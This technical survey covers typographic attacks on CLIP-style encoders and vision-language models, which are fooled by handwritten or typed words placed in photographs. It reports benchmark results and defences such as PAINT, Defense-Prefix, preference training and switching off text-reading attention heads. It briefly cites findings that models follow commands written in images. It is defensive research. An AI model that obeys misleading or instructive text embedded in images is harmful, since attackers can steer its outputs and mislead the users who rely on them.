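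Typed text is mostly a good substitute for handwriting when testing encoders. Among encoders that scored over 90% on the clean images, handwritten notes fooled a model on an average of 359 images, and typed notes also fooled it on 341 of these. Typed notes succeeded on another 154 images, probably because print is easier to read than handwriting. The results overlapped less for generative models. Handwriting fooled them on an average of 325 images and typed text on 297, but only 201 images fooled them in both forms. Typed text therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how often a generative model will fail, but it doesn't reliably predict which photographs will fool it.

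### A choice between two labels

To test an encoder, Westerhoff and colleagues compared each image's vector with the vectors for two typed labels, the object's name and the attack word. They averaged each label's vector over 32 phrasings, such as "a photo of a clock". The generative models had to answer "What entity is depicted in the image?" by choosing between the same two labels, marked (a) and (b).

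This format allows a comparison of very different models, but it limits what can be concluded from the scores. Telling a clock from a taxi is easy, so most models scored at least 97% on the clean images, and such a score is weak evidence of how well they recognise objects in general. The format also guarantees that the attack word is among the candidates. A shop's product classifier might have no "taxi" label, and the test would then exaggerate the risk. The test also can't detect a note that pushes a model from "clock" to some third answer. For generative models, the question includes the attack word, so the results may not carry over to open-ended questions.

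A model can also do well on this test because it never learned to read. Thirteen of the encoders had very little training, and the notes changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points. Seven of them scored between 88% and 91% on the clean images and between 90% and 91% on the attacked ones. These seven were more accurate under attack than most of the fully trained encoders, but they recognise objects less reliably, which makes them a poor choice despite their robustness.

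Handwritten notes lowered the encoders' accuracy by an average of 26 points, and typed notes by 36. Without the 13 barely trained models, the average drop for handwritten notes would be about 30 points.

### Training data and the amount of training

The clearest evidence about training data comes from ViT-B-16, a medium-sized vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. The OpenCLIP team trained versions of it on ten datasets, several of which are subsets of CommonPool, the raw web collection behind the DataComp benchmark. The table shows nine of these models. The second column gives the number of image-caption pairs each model processed during training, including repeats.

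| Training data | Pairs processed | Clean | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions that match ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| CommonPool, images that match ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 98.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| CommonPool, basic filtering | 1 billion | 98.6% | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
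| DataComp, large | 1 billion | 98.2% | 80.1% | 69.5% |
| CommonPool, LAION-style filtering | 1 billion | 97.6% | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP score | 1 billion | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| DataComp, extra large | 13 billion | 99.1% | 68.4% | 53.1% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |

The models that processed one billion pairs differ mainly in how their developers selected the data. Filtering CommonPool by caption produced a model with 91.8% accuracy under attack, while filtering it by CLIP score produced one with 71.2%. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, so weaker object recognition does not explain the gap. The developers computed the scores with OpenAI's CLIP, and these scores tend to be higher for captions that repeat the text in the image. OpenAI's own ViT-B-16 had 39.7% accuracy under attack.

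The difference between the 91.8% and LAION-2B's 69.2% cannot be attributed entirely to the data, because the LAION-2B model also processed about 34 times as many pairs, which gave it far more opportunity to learn to read. The number of pairs can make a large difference. Of the two DataComp models, which both learned from data curated by the same project, the one with 13 billion pairs scored 68.4% under attack, compared with 80.1% for the one with one billion.

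The larger DataComp model also trained on more distinct images, so that comparison doesn't isolate the amount of training. A better comparison is between two versions of a bigger encoder, ViT-g-14, both trained on LAION-2B. The version that processed 12 billion pairs scored 69.3% and the version that processed 34 billion scored 61.9%, with almost identical accuracy on clean images. Longer training on the same data appears to make a model easier to fool, although the batch sizes also differed.

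These comparisons suggest that much of LAION-2B's apparent disadvantage comes from the extra training. A model trained on one billion pairs from CommonPool, filtered in the LAION style, scored 79.2%, ten points above the LAION-2B model. That difference is close to the 12-point gap between the two DataComp models.

Filtering by CLIP score also lowered accuracy on handwritten notes when a larger encoder was trained for longer. ViT-L-14 models that processed 13 billion pairs from CommonPool scored 74.7% without filtering and 57.6% with it. LAION-style filtering made almost no difference to handwritten notes at this scale (74.9%), but it lowered accuracy on typed notes from 68.6% to 59.1%. It is unclear why the results differed between the two kinds of note.

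### Loss, patch size and model size

SigLIP models were generally harder to fool than CLIP models. SigLIP's loss treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas CLIP's loss scores each pair relative to others in the batch. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two SigLIP and two CLIP encoders trained on the same dataset. Under attack, the SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% accuracy and the CLIP encoders 69.0%. Almost all of this difference comes from the larger model of each type, as the smaller SigLIP model scored 77.7% and the smaller CLIP model 76.7%.

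The SigLIP models trained on WebLI, Google's own web collection, did even better, at 81% to 90%. But the test included no CLIP models trained on WebLI, so the data could be responsible rather than the loss. A multilingual SigLIP model scored 89.7%, while an otherwise similar model scored 81.0%, which suggests that the data matters. All of SCAM's attack words are in English, and a model that learns from captions in many languages may learn less about English words.

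Patch size is more directly connected to reading, because smaller patches preserve more detail in the shapes of letters. Six training collections have both a ViT-B-32 and a ViT-B-16 model, whose patches are 32 and 16 pixels wide. The model with smaller patches was easier to fool in every collection except LAION-400M. The scores were 60.8% and 39.7% for OpenAI's data, and 74.7% and 69.2% for LAION-2B.

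Enlarging the image while keeping the patches the same size spreads each letter over more patches, but this finer detail does not always make the attack stronger. Accuracy fell from 40.1% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-L-14 when the image width rose from 224 to 336 pixels, but it rose from 81.4% at 224 pixels to 85.7% at 512 for SigLIP's ViT-B-16. More detail probably helps a model recognise the object as well as the writing, and which effect is stronger may depend on the training.

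Westerhoff and colleagues also report that OpenAI's vision transformers did better on average than its ResNets (43.6% versus 35.8%). Most of the gap is due to the transformer with the largest patches. Without it, the transformers would average 37.9%, so the choice between the two designs seems to matter little.

An encoder's size had no noticeable relationship with how much accuracy it lost, but across all 99 encoders, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

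### What the language model adds

The generative models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested are from 2024 and 2025. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
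| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The LLaVA models are the most informative because they all use the same OpenAI encoder, a ViT-L-14 for images 336 pixels wide. Tested alone, this encoder chose the object for 33.9% of the images with handwritten notes, one of the lowest scores. LLaVA 13B scored 58.0% with the same encoder, and LLaVA 34B scored 84.9%.

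A language model cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. So unless LLaVA's later training improved the encoder, the encoder's patch vectors must have contained enough information to identify the object in most of the pictures where the encoder alone chose the note. LLaVA's language model can use that information even if the writing dominates the encoder's summary vector.

This is evidence that how a model uses its representations matters, as well as what they contain. LLaVA's 34B version correctly answered 69.3% of TextVQA's questions about text in images, compared with 66.9% for the 13B version. The larger model was therefore better at both reading and ignoring the note, which suggests a kind of robustness that the barely trained encoders lack. Westerhoff and colleagues caution that reading ability doesn't guarantee robustness, citing Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024),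 who found that models that read well were more susceptible to commands written in images.

It is less clear whether a larger language model helps. LLaVA 34B uses Yi as its language model and LLaVA 13B uses Vicuna, so the two differ in more than size. LLaVA 7B did as well as LLaVA 13B, and Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B scored 14 points below LLaVA 34B. The 8B LLaVA-OneVision that Lu and colleagues tested beat all of these models, which suggests that newer training methods can help as much as a larger model.

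Westerhoff and colleagues also added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but the models' accuracy was largely unchanged. A model given this general warning still has to work out whether "taxi" is the attack or the answer, and if it treats the note as evidence of what is in the picture, it may not detect an attack.

### Whether the weakness comes from the encoder

On the benchmark's project page, *Real-world Typographic Attack* (2025), Westerhoff states that generative models "inherit" the vulnerability from their image encoders. In the version published in a journal in March 2026, Westerhoff and colleagues write more cautiously that the vulnerability "appears to carry over". The main evidence is that the smaller LLaVA models, which use one of the most vulnerable encoders, did badly.

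An experiment in the study's appendix tested whether LLaVA simply inherits its encoder's weakness. The researchers trained a new version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with a different encoder, CLIPA, which has a similar architecture but was trained differently. On its own, CLIPA scored 74.8% on the handwritten notes, 41 points more than OpenAI's encoder. If LLaVA did inherit the weakness, the new version should have been much harder to fool.

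| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIPA encoder alone | 99.6% | 74.8% | 65.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with OpenAI encoder | 97.2% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with CLIPA encoder | 89.7% | 45.5% | 46.1% |

The more robust encoder brought no clear benefit. The new version did worse on the handwritten notes, but it also did worse on clean images, so the fairer comparison is the accuracy each version lost. That was 42 points with OpenAI's encoder and 44 with CLIPA. Results on two other sets of photographed attacks differed by only about one point.

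The encoder's score may not reflect what the language model can read. CLIPA's summary vector may favour the object while its patch vectors still show the letters clearly enough for the language model to read them. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because it covered only one language model and two encoders, and the researchers did not adjust the training settings for CLIPA. The new version's lower scores on general tests, such as a fall from 64.3% to 60.2% on MMBench, suggest that the language model was not making good use of the new encoder.

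Gemma 3 also doesn't fit the claim well. Its encoder is a SigLIP model, and the SigLIP encoders trained on WebLI all scored at least 81% by themselves, yet Gemma 3 12B scored 52.0%. Gemma's encoder is not identical to the ones tested, but the result suggests that a language model can add a weakness as well as compensate for one.

Changing an encoder without replacing it has also had little effect on generative models. Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off attention heads that focus on text in the encoders of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. A related change to five CLIP encoders had raised their accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points. However, the researchers may have missed some important heads in the generative models, because many of these models have no class token and the search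 used the first visual token instead.

Westerhoff and colleagues cite Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), who gave LLaVA an encoder trained to resist deliberately altered images and found that the model withstood several kinds of attack better, including typographic ones. An encoder's training may therefore affect how well a generative model resists such attacks, even if SCAM scores are a poor way to choose an encoder.

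## Defences that retrain CLIP or add a learned prompt

Retraining CLIP on images without text takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to correct a trained model. The two best-known trained defences are PAINT, which adjusts the image encoder's weights, and Defense-Prefix, which leaves CLIP unchanged and adds one learned token to the candidate labels. Both make CLIP harder to fool with little loss of accuracy on clean images. But on a test of 1,000 real photographs, a small CLIP model with either defence still misclassified more than 40%, and newer methods outperform both.

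### PAINT: averaging old and new weights

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, often makes the model worse at other tasks. To limit this damage, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, proposed PAINT, short for Patching with Interpolation. They fine-tuned a copy of CLIP's image encoder on a task that CLIP did badly, keeping the text encoder frozen, and then averaged the old and new weights:

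$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it, an $\alpha$ of 0.65 gives 0.265. The researchers tried a range of values for $\alpha$, which requires no further training. They tested each on held-out images from the new task and from a task CLIP already did well, usually ImageNet, and kept the value with the highest average accuracy.

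The table shows the effect for a small CLIP model that they fine-tuned to recognise makes and models of car.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 63.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| 0.50 | 62.0% | 75.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.65 | 60.6% | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| 1 (fine-tuned copy) | 55.2% | 79.2% | 67.2% |

At 0.65, the patched model keeps almost all of the improvement on cars and loses only 2.8 points on ImageNet, compared with 8.2 for the fine-tuned copy. Averaging probably works here because fine-tuning changes the network only slightly, especially when the network is large. Averaging two neural networks doesn't always produce one that works. The larger ViT-L/14 lost less than one point on ImageNet in each of nine such experiments. Patching it took about one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train it from scratch.

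### From computer text to sticky notes

To defend against typographic attacks, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of 397 kinds of scene, with the name of a wrong scene added to each photograph in a computer font. They tested the patched model on 110 photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes, such as an artichoke labelled "pineapple" and calipers labelled "ruler". The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

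Patching ViT-L/14 on synthetic attacks raised its accuracy on photographs of real attacks by 41 percentage points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one. None of the objects or written words in the test were among the 397 scene categories, so the model had not merely learned to ignore particular words. Larger models were easier to fool before patching but benefited more from it.

Fine-tuning trained the model to name the scene when the text in the image conflicted with it. This may well have weakened the model's ability to read text in general, which the ImageNet score does not measure.

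### Defense-Prefix: one learned token

CLIP's text encoder first converts each word of a phrase into a vector from a fixed vocabulary. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) adds one token to this vocabulary and trains only its vector. The token, written here as "DP", goes directly before the class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a DP dog".

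They trained the vector on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, using pairs of images: a clean photograph $x$, and a copy $\bar{x}$ with a wrong class name added. Let $p$ be CLIP's probabilities with ordinary labels and $p^{\text{DP}}$ its probabilities with the prefix. For an image whose correct label is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p^{\text{DP}}(y \mid \bar{x}) + \lambda \sum_i p(i \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(i \mid x)}{p^{\text{DP}}(i \mid x)}$$

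The first term, the defence loss, is small when CLIP recognises the object despite the wrong word. The second, the identity loss, is small when the prefix leaves CLIP's answers on clean images unchanged. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3. When they left out the identity loss, average accuracy on ten ordinary image collections fell from 60.9% to 55.4%, so the prefix then damages the meaning of the class names.

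### Why changing the labels can help

Changing the typed labels can counter a word in the image because CLIP's answer depends on how well the image vector matches each label's vector. A label whose match is less affected by writing in the image weakens the attack.

The earlier simplified example, in which each label's vector lies halfway between what an object looks like and its written name, shows how this could work. Suppose the labelled apple has the image vector

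$$x = 0.6\,o_{\text{apple}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{iPod}}$$

where $o$ stands for an object's appearance and $w$ for a written word, and all these directions are at right angles. With ordinary labels, the similarity is $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.42, for "apple" and $0.8/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.57, for "iPod". If the prefix changes each label's vector to $0.9\,o + 0.44\,w$, the similarities become 0.54 and 0.35, and "apple" wins. The image vector is the same in both cases.

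Generated pictures suggest that the prefix does something similar in the real model. Azuma and Matsui used CLIP to guide an image generator toward phrases such as "peas" and "corn". With ordinary phrases, the generator often drew the words. When they added the prefix, it still drew the objects, but the writing became nonsense. The prefix apparently weakens the match between a label and its spelling, although a few sample pictures are weak evidence.

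The defence works without changing the image encoder, which supports the finding by Dreyer and colleagues that some of CLIP's errors arise when it compares image vectors with labels. The prefix cannot help when the writing in the image has kept all information about the object out of the image vector.

### The RTA-100 photographs

Few photographs of real attacks were available, so Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs covering 100 object categories. They tagged each object with the handwritten name of another category in the set, such as "pen" on a frisbee. They chose the tag colour, pen colour and lettering style at random, and took the photographs from 10 centimetres to two metres away.

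The table compares the defences on ViT-B/32, a smaller model than the one on which PAINT gained 41 points. It includes the learned projection by Materzyńska and colleagues. The "clean" and "synthetic" columns show averages over ten image collections, and the other columns show results on sets of real photographs.

| Method | Clean | Synthetic attacks | Materzyńska set (171 photographs) | PAINT set (110) | RTA-100 (1,000) |
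|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 71.9% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

PAINT did best on synthetic attacks, but Defense-Prefix did better than PAINT on all three sets of real photographs. Azuma and Matsui conclude that Defense-Prefix works better when the appearance of the text changes. In their tests, PAINT gained only eight points on its own 110 photographs, so the 41 points reported earlier should not be taken as typical. Azuma and Matsui used a smaller model, different training images and a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.35, any of which could explain the weaker result.

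Azuma and Matsui average accuracy over the three real sets with equal weight, and Defense-Prefix scores 64.5% to the projection's 63.6%. If every photograph counts equally, the two are almost tied, with 773 and 770 correct answers out of 1,281. The main advantage of Defense-Prefix is that it loses only 0.6 points on clean images, while the projection loses 12.

### Object detection

Azuma and Matsui also tested the prefix on RegionCLIP, a system that locates objects by comparing parts of an image with text labels. Its developers had fine-tuned its image encoder, so PAINT or the learned projection would require new training. The prefix needed no new training because it changes only the labels.

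The researchers added wrong words to the objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They measured detection with AP50, a score from 0 to 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. When they supplied the correct boxes, the attack lowered the score from 65.5 to 25.0, and the learned prefix raised it to 41.0. When the system had to find the boxes itself, the score fell from 29.6 to 11.0, and the prefix recovered only 3.4 points. The prefix transfers easily to detection, but it leaves most of the damage in place, particularly in the second, more realistic test.

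### Practical differences

| | PAINT | Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The image encoder's weights | One word vector |
| Training data | Labelled images with wrong words added, plus clean images for choosing $\alpha$ | Clean and attacked copies of labelled images |
| Image vectors already in storage | Need recomputing | Remain valid |
| Ability to read | Uncertain after patching | Unchanged when the user omits the prefix |
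| Use in a generative model such as LLaVA | Possible in principle | No place for the prefix |

Defense-Prefix is easier to add to an existing system, and easier to remove. A user could include the prefix when classifying objects and omit it when searching for street signs. But someone has to decide whether to use it for each task, and an image may contain both a misleading note and a useful sign.

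These defences are harder to apply to generative models. LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so there are no class names to put the prefix before. A developer could install an image encoder modified with PAINT, but the language model learned to use the original encoder's patch vectors. Neither team tested its defence in such a model, and the experiment with a more robust encoder in LLaVA gives little reason to expect a large benefit.

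### Training CLIP on preferences

*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) defends CLIP with a training method borrowed from language models. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, using a loss such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For CLIP, the image takes the place of the question and the labels are the possible answers. For the apple labelled "iPod", "apple" is the preferred answer and "iPod" is the other one. The researchers produced these pairs automatically from synthetic attacks, so no people had to judge them.

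Training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. If the text encoder is also frozen, the improvement on one image is

$$h = \frac{1}{\tau}\,(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})\cdot(t_{\text{object}} - t_{\text{word}})$$

Here $u$ is the image's vector, $t$ is a label's vector, and $1/\tau$ is CLIP's scaling factor. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how much the model may differ from the original.

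In the earlier invented example, the labelled apple had a similarity of 0.25 to "apple" and 0.28 to "iPod". Suppose training changes these to 0.28 for "apple" and 0.22 for "iPod". With a scaling factor of 100, $h$ is 100 × (0.06 + 0.03), or 9, and with $\beta$ at 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.0001. The loss can hardly fall further, so more training on this image changes the model little. A separate penalty keeps the model's answers on clean images close to those of the original model.

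Afzali and colleagues also tried two related losses. IPO aims for a fixed value of $h$, and KTO treats each label separately as desired or undesired. KTO had the highest accuracy on synthetic attacks, averaging 51.7% over eight image collections, compared with 46.3% for PAINT and 40.6% for Defense-Prefix. Nearly half of its lead over PAINT came from one collection of satellite images. On clean images, KTO's accuracy was about 1.6 points below the original CLIP's.

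On real photographs, IPO had the highest average, 67.5% compared with 64.5% for Defense-Prefix. It scored 65.3% on RTA-100, seven points above Defense-Prefix, but only 59.4% on the PAINT set, where Defense-Prefix scored 63.6%. The PAINT scores may not be strictly comparable. All three preference-trained scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 96 photographs, not 110, so the researchers may have left some out.

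Their most useful addition is a way to adjust how much CLIP relies on writing after training has finished. In this version they trained only a matrix $W$ that multiplies CLIP's vectors. Any matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate the space and $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks each direction by a factor called a singular value. Raising these values to a power $t$ gives

$$W_t = U\,\Sigma^{t}\,V^{T}$$

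At $t = 0$ nothing is stretched and CLIP behaves as it originally did, while $t = 1$ gives the trained defence. A direction with a singular value of 1.1 counts 1.21 times as much as in the original CLIP at $t = 1$, about 2.1 times as much at $t = 4$, and less than half as much at $t = -4$. Increasing $t$ made CLIP favour the object, and decreasing it made CLIP favour the written word. The same matrix produced both effects, which supports the conclusion Materzyńska and colleagues drew from their projections, that reading and object recognition depend on largely separate directions. The matrix doesn't let CLIP do both at once, because CLIP became worse at recognising the object as it became better at reading.

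### Defences without fine-tuning

More recent work has moved away from fine-tuning CLIP. Hufe and colleagues switched off selected attention heads and described the results as competitive with the best fine-tuned defences. In 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues reported that a similar method, which needs no training, outperformed earlier supervised defences. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports the same for a method that trains a separate network to find the relevant heads but leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Neither 2026 method needs class labels to find the heads, whereas PAINT, Defense-Prefix and preference training learn from images with known correct answers.

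## Finding and switching off the attention heads that read

A small share of CLIP's attention heads carries much of the information about written words into the class token. Hufe and colleagues found these heads in five CLIP models and switched them off, a method they call Dyslexify. Accuracy on attacked images from a 100-category version of ImageNet rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. The method needs no fine-tuning, but it makes CLIP worse at reading. Similar changes have barely helped generative models.

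### Where written words become readable

Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers in which the class token begins to carry information about written words. They added a wrong category name to each image at a random position. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token's value, one to predict the object and the other to predict the added word.

The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was over 99% accurate at the last layer in all five models. The final class token therefore has enough information to identify which of 100 words is in the picture. But a probe could tell 100 words apart by their spelling, so this result doesn't show that the class token represents what the words mean.

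Within a layer, the attention heads usually made both probes more accurate, and the small network that processes each position separately usually made them less accurate. This makes sense because only attention heads can move information from the patches to the class token, so Hufe and colleagues searched only among the heads.

### Scoring heads by their attention to text

To find heads that focus on text, the researchers took 10,000 photographs that contained little writing and added words at the bottom, in the two lowest rows of patches. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to those patches. Let $A_t(x)$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch *t* of image *x* in a particular head. The Typographic Attention Score is

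$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the patches but excludes the class token's attention to itself. Dividing *T* by the number of images gives an average between 0 and 1 and does not change the ranking of the heads.

Suppose the class token in one head gives 40% of its attention to itself, 45% to the patches with text and 15% to the other patches. The head's score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If the text fills the two lowest rows of a 14 by 14 grid, it covers 28 of the 196 patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score only 0.14.

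Most heads in ViT-B, the smallest of the five models, did not attend more to the text than to the rest of the image. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers containing these heads.

A head that attends to the bottom of every image would also score highly, because the text was always at the bottom. The next step partly corrects for this by testing what happens when each head is missing.

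The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to respond to text itself. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to transfer often puts its weight on the class token, which then acts as an "attention sink". This head put more weight on the image patches when an image had text added. It also did so for some ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags.

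### Choosing the heads and removing them

Dyslexify selects heads one at a time:

1. Rank all the heads by their Typographic Attention Score.
2. Switch off the next head on the list, along with those already selected, and measure accuracy on clean and attacked images.
3. Skip the head if removing it does not improve accuracy on attacked images.
4. Stop if clean accuracy has fallen by one percentage point or more from the original model's. Otherwise, keep the head switched off.
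5. Stop after ten skipped heads in a row.

The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a selected head. It could therefore miss a better combination, but testing every combination of several hundred heads would be impossible.

Switching off a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still passes information between patches, so the patch vectors don't change. The table shows the results on ImageNet-100. The attack adds words to the images in a computer font.

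| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Hufe and colleagues report that the selected heads make up at most 10.1% of a model's attention heads, with the highest share in ViT-L. That percentage is based on 288 heads, or 12 in each of 24 layers. The standard ViT-L has 16 heads per layer, which would make the share 7.6%.

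The method chose its heads using ImageNet-100 training images, so photographs from other sources are a harder test. On RTA-100, the 1,000 photographs of handwritten tags, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly more on other datasets than on ImageNet-100. ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a collection of aircraft types and 1.2 on one of foods.

Reading accuracy falls much more. On a test in which CLIP matches a picture of a word to a short list of candidates, ViT-B dropped from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-bigG from 74.8% to 54.5%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their "dyslexic" models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. The larger models still read more than half the words, so other heads must also carry some of this information.

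### Turning the effect up and down

Switching a head off shows that it contributes to the attack, but the search kept only heads whose removal helped. In a second test, the researchers adjusted the same heads in both directions. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches so that everything still summed to 1:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\right]$$

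Here $A^{*}$ is the list of weights on the patches, and $\lVert A^{*}\rVert$ is their sum. In the example above, the head gave 40% of its attention to the class token, 45% to text and 15% to other patches. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, text gets 7.5% and other patches get 2.5%. With $\alpha$ at 0, they get 75% and 25%. The ratio of text to other patches stays the same, and only the total weight on the patches changes.

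Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry the misleading word into the class token.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* used a different method to choose heads and tested whether switching off any group of late heads would help. For each of five CLIP models, the researchers compared their selected heads with 20 random sets of the same size from the same late layers. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 13 to 23 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The random sets changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5 and +8 points on average, depending on the model, and lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Some random sets did well by chance, and for ViT-bigG the best of them came within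 0.2 points of the selected set.

### Misleading text on skin photographs

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L that other researchers had adapted to classify skin lesions. They wrote wrong diagnoses on the images. They selected the heads using one collection, ISIC2019, in which the model had to choose between "benign" and "malignant".

| Image collection | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, heads off | Clean, heads off |
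|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

On the Melanoma collection, the added text lowered the model's score by 22 points, and switching off the heads recovered 19 of them. The defence recovered only about half of the loss on BCN20k, which has eight diagnoses to choose from, and about a third on HAM10k, which has seven.

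The experiment shows that adapting CLIP to medicine does not remove its sensitivity to text. It gives little indication of how often a hospital would encounter such an attack, since someone would have to add a false diagnosis to the image. X-rays also often carry ordinary text, such as an "R" marking the right side, and Hufe and colleagues found that probes could read added words better in a related model trained on X-rays. They suggest that the markers in its training images may explain this, which would fit the evidence that models learn to read from their training data.

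### Measuring what a head carries

A head can attend to a patch with text on it without passing on anything about the letters; it might pass on the colour of the sign, for example. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore scored heads by both where they attend and what information they pass on.

Finding the directions in a head's output that represent concepts usually requires training a sparse autoencoder. Liu and colleagues instead drew random directions, 16 for each dimension of the space, and examined which patches each direction depended on.

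Let $A_j$ be the head's attention to patch *j*, and $V_j$ how strongly the vector it takes from that patch points in the chosen direction. The strength of the direction in the head's output is then

$$F = \sum_j A_j V_j$$

The attribution of a patch is how much *F* would change if the head paid slightly more attention to it. If $s_j$ is the raw attention score before the softmax turns all the scores into weights, the answer is

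$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

The term in brackets compares the patch with the weighted average of all patches. The weights sum to 1, so more attention to one patch means less for the others. Extra attention to a patch therefore strengthens the direction only if the patch is above that average. In this invented example with three patches, *F* is 0.96.

| Patch | Attention $A$ | Strength $V$ | Attribution $A(V-F)$ |
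|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.312 |
| Apple | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.072 |
| Background | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.384 |

The background receives the most attention but contributes nothing to this direction. A method that counted only attention would score the letters and the apple equally, even though the letters' attribution is more than four times the apple's.

Liu and colleagues then set negative attributions to zero and averaged the rest separately over the patches with text ($M_{\text{text}}$) and the patches without it ($M_{\text{other}}$). The normalised score is

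$$S = \frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

In the example, $M_{\text{text}}$ is 0.312 and $M_{\text{other}}$ is 0.036, the average of 0.072 and 0, so the score is about 0.90. A head's final score is the average over all its random directions and all the test images. By default, the method selects any head whose score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. It searches only the last fifth of the layers.

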